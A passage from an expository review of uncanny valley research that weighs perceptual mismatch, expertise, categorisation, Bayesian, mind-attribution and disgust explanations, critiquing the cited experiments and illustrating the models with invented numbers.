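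The participants had seen every clip before the scan and had been told which figures were robots, yet the android still produced its distinctive response. This favors the mismatch account, but the experiment did not establish that prediction error feels eerie. Saygin and colleagues say they cannot claim a causal link, and note that prediction error differs from conscious surprise. They also did not test a figure with a robot's looks and a person's movements, so it is unclear whether any mismatch would have the same effect or only a human appearance with a robot's movements.

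Burleigh and colleagues proposed another reading, that the android activates the brain's expectations for both people and robots, which then compete. Resolving such a conflict should involve the anterior cingulate cortex, but Saygin and colleagues did not report activity there. In *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (2018), Urgen, Kutas and Saygin later found further support for the prediction explanation in the brain's electrical responses.

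### Expertise makes small distortions worse

In *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, Diel and Lewis (2024) propose that the same flaw matters more in a human face than in a cartoon because people are experts at perceiving human faces. This expertise comes from *configural processing*, which means perceiving a face by the spatial relations among its parts. It lets people notice if the eyes are slightly too far apart. On this view, uncanniness rises linearly as a face becomes more distorted, and it rises more steeply for kinds of faces that people know well.

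They tested this on 120 psychology students with five types of faces: photographs of real people, cartoon versions, drawings, computer-generated faces and robots. They moved the eyes closer together or further apart and the mouth up or down in four equal steps, so each face had five levels of distortion, including the original. The students rated how uncanny, strange and humanlike each version looked.

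To measure expertise, Diel and Lewis used the fact that turning a face upside down disrupts configural processing. The students first viewed 60 undistorted faces, half of them upside down, and then had to pick them out from among 60 new ones. The inversion index for each type of face was

*S* = 1 − (accuracy for upside-down faces ÷ accuracy for upright faces).

For example, if students recognize 80% of upright faces and 60% of upside-down ones, *S* is 0.25. *S* is zero if turning the faces upside down doesn't affect recognition.

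The core of their model is a regression with an interaction term:

*U* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃(*D* × *S*) + error,

where *U* is uncanniness, *D* is the level of distortion, and the *b*s are numbers estimated from the data. The model also allows for differences between raters and between the original faces. One extra step of distortion changes uncanniness by *b*₁ + *b*₃*S*, so if *b*₃ is positive, distortion matters more for types of faces with a larger inversion index. With made-up values of 2 for *b*₁ and 10 for *b*₃, a step would add 2 points of uncanniness when *S* is zero and 4 points when *S* is 0.2.

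The interaction was positive and statistically significant. Distortion made faces uncannier, and the effect was stronger where the inversion index was higher. Diel and Lewis argue that the uncanny valley curve appears when someone pools these separate lines and plots all the faces against human likeness. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears once the data are divided into groups.

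They also claim that their model fits the data better than the traditional curve, but the version that did so also included the type of face and its human likeness. That version accounted for 46% of the variation in uncanniness, compared with 43% for a cubic curve based on human likeness. Without those additions, distortion, the inversion index and their interaction accounted for 37%. (The 43% and 37% figures include the allowances for raters and original faces.) So the results support the idea that distortion matters more for some faces than for others, but they don't show that expertise can replace human likeness in the explanation.

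Turning faces upside down, the test of viewers' expertise, significantly impaired recognition of real faces and cartoons but made almost no difference for computer-generated faces. Computer-generated people are a standard example of the uncanny valley, and if viewers don't apply their expertise to them, expertise can't be what makes them eerie. Perhaps these faces were too crude for viewers to use that expertise.

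Comparing types of faces can't show that expertise causes anything, because real faces differ from robots in many other ways. To test that, researchers have to give people new expertise. Diel and Lewis (2022) did this in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, using greebles. Psychologists invented these computer-generated objects, each with a body and four protruding parts, to study how people learn to tell similar things apart. Diel and Lewis randomly assigned 45 students to two groups. One group spent about an hour a day for five days learning the names of 30 greebles and the five families they belonged to. The other group had never seen a greeble.

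Both groups then rated normal greebles and distorted ones, in which three of the four parts were in the wrong place. The untrained students found the two kinds about equally uncanny, while the trained students found the distorted greebles much uncannier than the normal ones, by 1.2 standard deviations. The trained students also rated the distorted greebles as uncannier than the untrained students did, so the training had not simply made them fonder of the normal ones. Novelty doesn't explain the result either, because the trained students were also seeing blends of several greebles for the first time and did not find those uncanny.

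This is the best evidence that learning what is normal can make abnormal things uncanny, even when they aren't human. But greebles look somewhat like living creatures, so training may have made them seem more alive, and the distortion may then have disrupted that impression. Students who learned the greebles better did not find the distorted ones any uncannier, which is surprising if expertise is responsible. Diel and Lewis also tested only one pattern of distortion and did not look for a valley.

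Experiments with famous people and cartoon characters support a similar conclusion. In another 2022 paper, *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, Diel and Lewis found that distortion had a stronger effect on realistic faces than on unrealistic ones, and on upright faces than on upside-down ones. But when they analyzed all the faces together, knowing a particular face did not significantly change the effect of distorting it. Experience with human faces in general may therefore matter more than experience with one person's face.

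### How two smooth trends can make a valley

The expertise account has an interesting mathematical consequence, which a simple example can illustrate. The numbers here are invented and don't come from any experiment. Let *h* be human likeness, from 0 for a machine to 1 for a person. Suppose that a figure's deviation from a normal human appearance is 1 − *h*, which falls steadily as the figure becomes more human. Suppose also that viewers' sensitivity to deviations is *h*⁴, which rises steadily and is steepest near the human end. If eeriness is deviation multiplied by sensitivity, then

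eeriness = *h*⁴(1 − *h*).

| Human likeness | Deviation | Sensitivity | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.410 | 0.082 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.041 |

Eeriness peaks at *h* = 0.8, although neither trend peaks there. It is low at both ends because viewers aren't sensitive to the many flaws in a machine-like figure, and a nearly perfect figure has few flaws, though viewers are extremely sensitive to them. The position of the peak depends on how fast sensitivity grows with *h*. If sensitivity were *h* instead of *h*⁴, the peak would be at 0.5, and if it were *h*⁹, at 0.9. The valley could therefore easily fall in different places for different sets of figures.

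A peak in eeriness need not produce a dip in liking. Suppose people like figures more as they become more human, but eeriness counts against them:

liking = *h* − *k* × eeriness,

where *k* is the weight that viewers give to eeriness. With *k* = 4, liking rises all the way from machine to human, though it rises more slowly in the middle. With *k* = 10, it climbs to about 0.25, falls to about −0.04 near *h* = 0.75, and then climbs to 1, which is the shape that Mori drew. The dip appears only when *k* is above about 4.6. The same eerie faces could therefore produce an uncanny valley curve in one study and a steady rise in another, just because the questions or the setting made eeriness matter more.

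### Difficulty in deciding what something is

The classification account begins with *categorical perception*, the tendency to see things that vary gradually as belonging to separate groups. When people perceive faces this way, they can tell two faces apart more easily if the faces are on opposite sides of a category boundary than if both are on the same side, even when the physical difference is equal. They usually take longest to label faces at the boundary.

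People do perceive at least some series of faces this way. Kätsyri and colleagues found four studies in which viewers divided a series of blended faces into artificial and human at a clear boundary, and three of these also found that faces on opposite sides of the boundary were easier to tell apart than faces on the same side. But only two of the studies that met the reviewers' standards had tested whether boundary faces are unpleasant, and neither found that viewers reacted worse to them. In one of the two, viewers responded more positively to faces that were harder to tell apart.

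Yamada, Kawabe and Ihaya (2013) showed viewers a series of faces running from cartoon to human. As the classification account predicts, viewers were slowest to classify the faces they liked least. The researchers found the same pattern in blends of real, cartoon and stuffed-toy dogs and, in a separate paper, in blends of a tomato and a strawberry. They proposed that people like things that are easy to process and dislike ambiguous pictures because they are hard to process.

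Kätsyri and colleagues excluded the result for human faces from their count. It came from a single pair of dissimilar faces, so ghosting and blurring may have produced the dip. Two participants volunteered that they had judged the pictures by how much blending noise they could see. Ferrey, Burleigh and Fenske (2015) pointed out in *Stimulus-category competition, inhibition, and affective devaluation* that the dog experiments had 12 or fewer participants each.

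Burleigh and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by altering three-dimensional digital models instead of blending photographs. In their first experiment, they made four attractive digital people less realistic by changing their facial proportions and reducing the number of flat surfaces that made up the face. They produced nearly 200 faces, and 162 students rated a selection. For all four models, eeriness fell in a straight line as human likeness rose. The students used the whole human-likeness scale, so the absence of a valley was probably not due to a narrow range of faces.

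In the second experiment, 47 students rated the faces with gray or realistic skin and a series of faces that ranged from human to goat-like. Eeriness again fell in a nearly straight line for the gray-to-realistic faces, but a cluster of faces in the goat series, near the middle of the human-likeness scale, was eerier than a straight line would predict. Burleigh and colleagues explain this as *category conflict*, in which a face with strong signs of two categories is uncomfortable to look at because it suggests two incompatible interpretations. They think Seyama and Nagayama's mixtures of doll and human features may have been eerie for the same reason.

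This subtle change brings the classification account close to the mismatch account. A face with both human and goat features is ambiguous, but its features also conflict, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Burleigh and colleagues also never tested where viewers drew the boundary between human and goat. The bump was modest, since a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation in average eeriness and a cubic curve for 91%. They saw no bump when they plotted eeriness against the amount of goat they had built into each face, instead of against viewers' ratings of human likeness.

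Hybrids are also unfamiliar, which may be enough to make people dislike them. Burleigh and Schoenherr tested this in *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* (2015) by training people to sort things into categories and varying how often they saw each example. How well people sorted the examples depended on the boundary between the categories, but their feelings about an example also depended on how often they had seen it.

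### Does ambiguity itself feel bad?

Ferrey and colleagues offered a more detailed explanation of why ambiguity might be unpleasant. When a picture strongly suggests two things at once, the brain has to settle on one and suppress the other. Earlier experiments on attention had found that people come to dislike things they have had to suppress or ignore. Ferrey and colleagues reasoned that suppressing one interpretation of an ambiguous picture would likewise make people like the picture less. If so, the effect should also occur with pictures of nonhuman things, and people should least like the pictures in which the two interpretations compete most strongly.

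A first group of 60 students saw three series of line drawings, each of which gradually changed one animal into another. The middle drawing could be seen as either animal, like the well-known picture that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. In all three series, the students liked the middle drawings less than the unambiguous ones, by 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second group of 69 students rated computer-made series that each ran from a man to a robot, stag, tiger, lion or bird. The exact midpoint scored lowest in every series. Liking fell from 0.54 at the ends of the robot series to 0.26 in the middle, and from 0.52 to 0.34 on average in the animal series.

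The drawings are good evidence that people slightly dislike ambiguous pictures, because they contain no blended photographs or human features. But the drop was at most about a third as large as in the robot series, so ambiguity alone may account for only a small part of the reaction to a half-human figure. The rest could come from conflicting features, the strangeness of a hybrid or, in the robot series, visual faults left by the blending software.

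Ferrey and colleagues also reported that most individuals showed the valley, but the averages are stronger evidence. In each human series, between 72% and 79% of individuals gave their lowest rating to an intermediate picture. Five of the seven pictures were intermediate, so random ratings would give the same result about 71% of the time. The figures for the animal drawings, 80% to 87%, are further above chance.

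Two other gaps matter more. Ferrey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure suppression, so their results show that ambiguous pictures are less likable, but not why. They also asked only about liking, not eeriness. A drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit may be mildly annoying, but few people would call it eerie.

### Moore's model: conflicting cues at a boundary

The mismatch and classification accounts could both be partly right. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports an experiment in which 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and humans, and both atypical features and ambiguous appearances provoked aversion. In 2012, Moore proposed a mathematical model that could join the two accounts. In this model, eeriness depends on conflicting features, and the category boundary has a special role in how strongly they conflict.

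Moore's Bayesian model treats perception as a best guess that combines sensory evidence with what a person already expects. It extends a model by Feldman and colleagues of the *perceptual magnet effect*, which researchers have described mainly in vowel perception, according to *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect*. A listener who hears an unclear vowel perceives it as closer to a typical example than it is. This effect also makes two sounds on opposite sides of a category boundary seem further apart than they are.

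Moore applied this to the separate features of a face. In an invented example, let 0 be a typical artificial feature, 1 a typical human one and 0.5 the boundary between them. A face has eyes at 0.45 and skin at 0.55. Because they fall on opposite sides of the boundary, we perceive the eyes as more artificial than they are, say at 0.35, and the skin as more human, say at 0.65. A physical difference of 0.10 has become a perceived difference of 0.30. If the eyes are instead at 0.85 and the skin at 0.95, we perceive both as closer to 1, say at 0.90 and 0.97, and the difference shrinks to 0.07.

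Moore calls this disagreement in how far, and in which direction, perception shifts the features *perceptual tension*. In the example, the shifts are −0.10 and +0.10 for the face near the boundary, but +0.05 and +0.02 for the nearly human one, so tension is much higher near the boundary. But a face there whose features all provided the same evidence would produce no tension, however hard it was to classify.

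The model then predicts affinity as

*A* = *P* − *kT*,

where *P* is how often the viewer encounters things like this one, *T* is the tension, and *k* is how sensitive the viewer is to it. People see other people constantly, so *P* is highest at the human end and produces the general rise in Mori's graph. Tension takes a bite out of that rise near the boundary. If *k* is large enough, affinity drops below zero, as it does in Mori's graph.

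The model is elegant and explains why an ambiguous face might be harmless while one with conflicting features is not. But reproducing the shape of Mori's graph is a weak test, since Moore knew the shape in advance and *k* can be adjusted. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman also noted an odd implication of the first term. If affinity increases with how often we see something, we should like the most commonplace things best, but they may be boring.

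A more serious problem is that Moore's equation treats objects the same way as people and animals. A photograph of a camera with a computer-generated lens should create tension too, yet Chattopadhyay and MacDorman found that inconsistent realism made people and animals eerier but not objects. This is partly why the equation failed to predict eeriness when they first tested it on existing data. They suggest that experience from infancy onward sharpens our perception of human faces, so a small inconsistency can make a face seem unfamiliar while the same inconsistency in a camera goes unnoticed.

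They therefore replaced *P*, the frequency of encounters, with viewers' ratings of how familiar each picture looked. The revised equation closely followed eeriness ratings for human faces. This is an improvement, but it loses some of the appeal of Moore's original, which tried to derive affinity from things that could be measured without asking viewers how they felt. The revised equation uses people's judgment that a face looks unfamiliar to predict their judgment that it looks eerie, and those judgments may not be very different.

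## The mind explanation: machines that seem to feel

According to the mind explanation, eeriness comes from what people think is going on inside a figure, rather than from how it looks or moves, as the perceptual accounts hold. On this view, a humanlike robot is unnerving because its face suggests that it can feel, while people believe that machines can't. If so, a computer with no face should be creepy once people think it has feelings, and a man with a normal face should be creepy if people think he has none.

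*Mind attribution* means judging that something has a mind, whether or not it does. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people judge minds along two dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, including pain, hunger, fear and pleasure. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. People credit healthy adults with plenty of both, but they can also attribute one without much of the other. They think a newborn baby feels a great deal but can't plan, while a chess program seems to them to plan without feeling anything.

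### A robot, a supercomputer and a man without feelings

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that experience, not agency, causes the unease. In each of the three experiments they ran to test this, people rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

In the first experiment, 120 people from subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched 12 seconds of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts in view. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer. In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental abilities.

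| What people saw or read | Average unease |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar with its face visible | 1.77 |
| A computer that is powerful but otherwise normal | 1.22 |
| A computer that can plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| A computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| A man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

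Viewers who saw Kaspar's face also attributed more experience to it (1.71 out of 5, against 1.30 for the view from behind) but no more agency. Those who attributed more experience felt more uneasy, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could pass through a third variable, suggested that attributed experience explained part of the difference in unease. However, an average of 1.71 means that few viewers thought Kaspar could feel much, and viewers weren't very uneasy either. The clips also differed in other ways, since one showed a face and the other a bundle of wires, so any flaws in the face could also have contributed to the unease.

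The supercomputer avoids that problem because it has no face. People rated the computer with feelings about 4.4 standard deviations more unnerving than the normal one, so the two sets of ratings hardly overlapped. An effect that large is hard to believe, especially with only about 15 people per description. The descriptions also differed in more than experience and agency, because a hungry, frightened supercomputer sounds dangerous and one with self-control sounds reassuring. Gray and Wegner did not test a computer that feels only contentment, which would have helped separate the effect of having feelings from the effect of sounding dangerous.

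The man without feelings resembles a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a normal person but has no conscious experience. Gray and Wegner report that the descriptions explained 49% of the variation in unease, but the figure calculated from their own test statistic is about 24%, which is still a large effect. But someone who feels no pain or fear may also seem like a psychopath, so fear of what he might do could again explain some of the unease.

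Gray and Wegner explain all three results by proposing that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are unsettled when either expectation is violated. In a supplementary survey, however, 28 people rated how well various terms describe typical humans and computers, and the gap between the two was about the same for agency (such as planning) as for experience (such as feeling). If people see planning as just as foreign to computers as feeling, a computer that plans should also be unsettling. Gray and Wegner answer that experience matters more in people's gut reactions than in their stated beliefs, and they cite an unpublished word-association test in which people linked the human mind more closely with feeling. Their answer is plausible, but it leaves a key part of the theory with little published support.

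### Changing the mind and keeping the face

Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, kept the characters' appearance constant and changed only what participants believed about them. In virtual reality, 92 participants watched a man and a woman talking in a plaza. According to ZME Science, both characters were exhausted by the heat, and the woman was frustrated by her lack of free time and annoyed with a late friend. Stein and Ohler told participants that either computers or people controlled the characters, and that the characters were either following a script or acting on their own.

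The same characters seemed eerier when participants thought they were autonomous artificial intelligences. Ratings of their human likeness did not change, so the belief probably didn't make them eerier by making them look less human. Stein and Ohler called this effect the *uncanny valley of mind*. The name is a little misleading, since four combinations of beliefs are too few to show a valley-shaped curve. The experiment also can't separate experience from agency, because a computer that complains about its day on its own initiative seems to have both.

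Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, did separate them. In four online experiments, people read short texts about a new generation of robots. One text presented the robot as a tool, another as an agent that could plan and control itself, and a third as an "experiencer" that could feel. The experiencer was the eeriest and the tool the least eerie. Feeling mattered most, as Gray and Wegner had predicted, but planning also made the robot eerier, which they had not found. The robot's gender did not change this pattern. The effect was weaker when the text placed the robot in a nursing job, perhaps because people want a nurse to have feelings.

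In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) calculated from one of these experiments that the feeling robot was eerier than the tool by 1.08 standard deviations when the text mentioned no particular job. They then ran two larger, preregistered experiments, with 391 German speakers and 617 Americans. Participants read about a robot named Ellix, described either as able to think and feel or as simply following its programming. The thinking, feeling Ellix was eerier by 0.98 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second.

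These results replicate the basic finding from the supercomputer experiment, though the effect is much smaller than Gray and Wegner's. They don't test whether experience matters and agency doesn't, because Ellix had either both or neither. The effect also varied with readers' interest in technology. Among the German speakers, giving Ellix a mind raised eeriness by 2.00 points on a seven-point scale for people with little interest, but by only 0.97 for enthusiasts. The American sample showed a similar but smaller difference.

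All of these texts state outright that a robot can feel. Readers have nothing else to judge the robot by, and may well think of films in which such machines turn on their makers. "Uneasy" and "unnerved" describe that worry as well as the feeling of looking at a waxy face. The texts therefore provide good evidence that people dislike the idea of a machine that feels, but much weaker evidence that this idea makes near-human faces eerie.

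In a virtual reality study in Ratajczyk's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, 116 people played a conversational game with a character that looked either human or robotic. They believed that either an AI or another person controlled it. People found the robotic character eerier, but their belief about who controlled the character made no significant difference to its eeriness. That belief did affect how much they liked the character. People found a character's behavior more realistic when its looks and supposed mind matched, as with a robot controlled by an AI, and they liked characters with realistic behavior better.

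This result is hard to reconcile with Stein and Ohler's. The two may differ because Stein and Ohler's participants watched a conversation, whereas Ratajczyk's took part in one and may have paid more attention to the character in front of them. Ratajczyk's experiment also had only about 29 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect. But if belief mattered as much in a real conversation as it does on paper, even a sample of this size should probably have revealed it.

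In *More than appearance*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 80 people each. Greater mental ability made a robot less likable, but only if it looked human. That contradicts the supercomputer result, in which a machine with no human features was very unnerving. The effect appeared only when the mental abilities concerned the robot itself, not when it could read other people's minds. But Yin and colleagues treated low likability as a measure of eeriness, and people could dislike a clever, self-absorbed robot without finding it creepy.

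### Gaining a mind or losing one

If a robot is creepy because it seems to feel, convincing people that it can't feel should make it less creepy. Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 299 Americans watched the clip of Kaspar's face. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to dehumanize other people found the robot slightly less uncanny. This is weak evidence, because people who agree with questionnaire statements such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals" may simply be harder to upset.

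The second study was an experiment with 782 Americans. Half first read that robots have no emotions, feel no pain or pleasure and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits". Everyone then watched Kaspar with either its face or its mechanical parts visible. Reading the statement lowered the uncanniness of the face from 2.90 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on the mechanical version.

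Yam and colleagues ran the third study at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots check in the guests. A research assistant greeted 349 guests and gave half of them a similar message before they checked in with a humanoid or non-humanoid robot. The message lowered the humanoid robot's uncanniness rating from 3.93 to 3.14 and again made no difference to the rating of the non-humanoid one. It did not affect guests' satisfaction.

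Yam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed the purpose of such a heavy-handed message and answered accordingly. If so, their ratings of the non-humanoid robots should have fallen too. Those ratings were already near the bottom of the scale in the online experiment, but they averaged 3.07 in the hotel, so they had plenty of room to fall. The hotel result is therefore fairly persuasive evidence that the message changed how people felt about the humanoid.

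It is less clear that the message worked by removing the feelings people attributed to the robot. Online, people who didn't see the message rated the humanoid about 1.1 points more uncanny than the mechanical version, and attributed experience accounted for only 0.14 of that gap. In the hotel, it accounted for 0.40 of a gap of about 0.9. Yam and colleagues concede that the message may have made it easier to decide what the robot was, which would fit the classification account just as well.

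Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, defend nearly the opposite idea. They think an android is eerie because people at first take it for a living person and then withdraw that judgment. They call this the *dehumanization hypothesis*, a confusing name because Yam and colleagues call their cure "dehumanizing". They base the hypothesis on research into how the brain processes faces. People can detect a face within about 0.1 seconds, but recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest that they need about 0.4 seconds to tell a living face from a doll's, so they may take an android for a human in between.

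The two ideas make opposite predictions about giving an android more signs of mind, such as a more responsive gaze that makes it seem alive for longer. If androids are eerie because they are machines that seem to feel, this change should make them eerier. If they are eerie because they first seem to be people and then seem to be objects, it should make them less eerie, because viewers have less reason to abandon their first impression.

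Wang and colleagues asked 58 students to rate how alive 57 faces of people, androids and mechanical robots looked, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating for androids fell from 3.14 when the faces appeared for 0.1 seconds to 2.44 at 0.5 seconds and 2.37 at one second. Ratings of the other faces hardly changed. Wang and colleagues argue that this counts against Gray and Wegner's theory, which they take to imply that an android seems more alive the longer people look at it.

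But Gray and Wegner made no claim about what happens in the first second. Viewers might sense a mind almost at once and then feel uneasy because they know a machine shouldn't have one. The students also saw every face at the shortest exposure first, then at 0.5 seconds and finally at one second, so they had two chances to notice that an android was artificial before they rated it for the third time.

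A follow-up experiment suggests that such repetition matters. Two groups of 22 students rated the faces in a normal condition and in one where a filter removed either the fine or the coarse detail after the first 0.1 seconds. With the filter, the androids no longer seemed less alive when shown for longer. They were also rated slightly less uncanny, at 3.99 instead of 4.39 in one group and 3.83 instead of 4.07 in the other. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss of apparent life causes the eeriness.

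The filter can't explain the difference at the shortest exposure, because it never came on and the two conditions were identical. Yet the first group rated the androids 3.46 for looking alive in the normal condition and only 2.69 in the filtered one, and the second group showed almost the same difference. The students apparently completed the normal condition first, so they probably recognized the androids the second time. Because the filtered ratings started so low, they had little room to fall. Familiarity might also explain why the androids became less uncanny.

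Neither idea has passed a decisive test. Yam and colleagues' message that robots can't feel made humanoids less eerie, as the first idea predicts. But the second idea could still be right, because people who have just read that message may never see a mind in the android, and so have no impression of one to lose. To decide between the two ideas, researchers could give the message to some people before they meet an android and to others after they have talked with it for ten minutes. If eeriness comes from losing an apparent mind, the late message should make the android creepier.

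### Cause, consequence or a threat to human uniqueness

In the experiments with written descriptions, researchers chose at random who read about a machine that could feel. Those readers felt more uneasy, so the description caused the added unease. With a robot's face, it is much less certain that the impression of feeling comes before the unease. Viewers in the first Kaspar experiment rated both after watching the clip, and mediation analysis can't show which came first. People unsettled by Kaspar's stare may then be more willing to agree that the robot could feel fear.

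Yam and colleagues' online experiment also allows a rough check, because half of the participants watched Kaspar without reading the message, much as in the original. The face raised unease by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 in the original, but it raised attributed experience by only about 0.4, compared with 0.5. The samples and scales differed, so this comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that something about the face other than attributed feeling caused most of the unease. MacDorman's 2024 test of the mind explanation addressed this question more directly. Gray and Wegner themselves note that monkeys also show an uncanny valley effect, so mind attribution is unlikely to explain every case.

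Stein and Ohler suggest that emotionally aware computers are eerie because they threaten human distinctiveness, the sense that people have something no machine can have. On this view, feelings matter only because people consider them especially human. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found some support for this using pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. People thought the more humanlike robots were more likely to harm humanity. A blurred line between humans and machines helped to explain this, but the experience and agency people attributed to the robots did not. However, the study measured perceived danger, and a robot can seem dangerous without being eerie.

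In an earlier experiment by Ratajczyk, 94 people met four characters, ranging from clearly robotic to clearly human, in a virtual café. The more strongly they believed that human nature is unique, the eerier they found the eeriest character. This fits the idea that such characters threaten people's sense of human uniqueness, but it is only a correlation, and people with such beliefs may differ in other ways.

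Other results don't fit the idea well. Grundke and colleagues expected religious people to react more strongly to a robot with a mind, because monotheistic religions give humans a special place in creation. But religious belief did not significantly change the reaction in either of their experiments. Stein and Ohler consider empathy and social understanding particularly human, so a robot that reads other people's minds should be especially threatening. But in experiments by Yin and colleagues, this was the only kind of mental ability that did not make humanlike robots less likable. A threat to human uniqueness may add to some people's unease, but there is little reason to think it explains most of it.

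### Assistants that express feelings

Gray and Wegner predicted in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot might be unnerving if it conveyed emotions. Zhao, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Does the Uncanny Valley Effect Exist When Voice Assistants Have Minds*, tested a related idea with voice assistants, varying how much experience and agency they seemed to have and whether they looked like a human or a machine. Experience affected how human, eerie and attractive the assistants seemed, while agency had no overall effect. A humanlike appearance made them seem eerier and more attractive.

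The answer is therefore both eeriness and attraction, at least for the 34 people in this experiment. The attraction seems to have mattered more, since more attractive assistants gave people more pleasure, whereas eeriness had no direct effect on their emotions. Zhao and colleagues still advise designers to be careful about giving assistants humanlike emotional experiences. That is sensible, but their results suggest that a slightly eerie assistant can be pleasant to use. The sample is too small to show that eeriness does no harm.

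Expressing a feeling is also different from convincing someone that the feeling is real. Gray and Wegner point out that people happily describe a car as upset, and argue that it would be unnerving only if the car really were. Users can likewise read an assistant's "I'm so sorry to hear that" as ordinary politeness. But the descriptions of Ellix and the supercomputer stated as fact that the machine could feel, which ruled out such a reading. Their large effects are therefore a better guide to how people would react to an assistant they believed was conscious than to one that merely sounds sympathetic.

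## The disgust explanation: disease, threat and evolution

People recoil from rotten meat without thinking about bacteria. According to the disgust explanation, an android's waxy skin or crooked smile triggers a similar reaction because a person who looks slightly wrong may be ill, and avoiding sick people helped our ancestors survive. This would explain why the reaction is unpleasant. The perceptual accounts explain how viewers notice that something is off, but not why they find it unpleasant rather than funny or interesting.

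### From a flawed face to a risk of infection

The best-known version is *pathogen avoidance*. Its argument has three steps:

1. Visible defects can be signs of disease. People can't see germs, so they rely on clues such as a rash or an unsteady walk.
2. The risk of infection rises with genetic similarity, because a germ that thrives in one body is more likely to survive in a similar one. A sick person is therefore more dangerous to us than a sick fish.
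3. Human likeness is a rough guide to genetic similarity, so the same defect should be more repellent the more human a figure looks.

There is good evidence for the first step. *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality* (Diekhof, Kastner and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which researchers gave volunteers a bacterial toxin that causes brief inflammation. Other people noticed signs as subtle as pale lips, redder eyes and a changed gait. People also react with disgust to birthmarks and cleft palates, which aren't contagious. Evolution could favor such mistakes because missing a real infection can be fatal, while avoiding a healthy person usually does little harm. An android can't be ill, but it could trigger the same mistaken reaction.

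The third step is weaker. It fits MacDorman's observation in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* that subtle flaws seem eerie only in very humanlike robots, but the expertise account predicts that too. All humans are also close relatives compared with other animals, so our ancestors needed only to recognize a sick person. Nothing in their lives would have trained them to respond differently to a face that is 80% human than to one that is 95% human.

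The account makes several predictions of its own. People who are easily disgusted, especially by germs, should find near-human figures eerier, and so should people who have just been thinking about disease. Flaws that look like symptoms, such as blotchy skin, should be eerier than equally noticeable flaws that don't, such as a visible seam. Other species should react similarly to flawed images of their own kind. Objects that don't resemble living things should not be eerie at all.

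### Who finds androids eerie

Ho, MacDorman and Pramono (2008) had people rate 18 moving figures, which varied in human likeness, on 27 emotions. Burleigh and Schoenherr cite the study as support for the disease account because disgust explained a significant part of the variation in eeriness. But "eerie" and "creepy" were associated mainly with fear, and also with several other emotions, including disgust, shock and nervousness. That pattern suggests a reaction to danger in general at least as much as to disease.

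In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) had at least 489 participants watch videos of androids and complete questionnaires on nine traits. They counted people as more sensitive if they rated the androids as eerier and less warm. Four traits predicted both ratings: neuroticism, anxiety (a part of neuroticism), religious fundamentalism and "animal reminder sensitivity". Two others, worry about making mistakes and a tendency to become distressed by other people's suffering, predicted eeriness but not warmth.

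Animal reminder sensitivity is disgust at things that remind us that we are mortal animals, such as corpses and mutilated bodies. In the model that best described the data, it raised eeriness directly, whereas religious fundamentalism did so indirectly, through people's attitudes to robots. This is the most relevant result for the disgust explanation, but a similar result for contamination disgust, which questionnaires measure separately and which is most closely tied to germs, would be better evidence for pathogen avoidance. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* counts MacDorman and Entezari's study as indirect evidence for pathogen avoidance, then cites what appears to be the same result in favor of a rival account based on the fear of death.

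Other traits predict eeriness at least as well as disgust sensitivity does. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, tested five traits. Fear of clowns predicted how uncanny people found distorted faces, bodies, androids and clowns, while disgust sensitivity predicted reactions to only some of the images. But fear of clowns may itself be an uncanny valley effect, so it doesn't explain much. Sasaki, Ihaya and Yamada (2017), in *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley*, used images that blended dolls with photographed people. Participants who are generally cautious about new or threatening things found some of the blends eerier. A cautious person may avoid germs, strangers and odd-looking dolls without one of these aversions causing the others.

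These correlations don't show that disgust causes eeriness. Someone who calls an android both "disgusting" and "eerie" may be describing one feeling with two words. The eeriness could also come first and make the android's skin seem disgusting. Anxious people may also give higher ratings on every scale that measures something unpleasant. Burleigh (2015) points out another problem in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*: group averages can hide very different patterns in individuals. For example, a person who finds every robot eerie will give androids high ratings because they dislike robots in general, which isn't evidence of an uncanny valley.

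### An immune response without the eeriness

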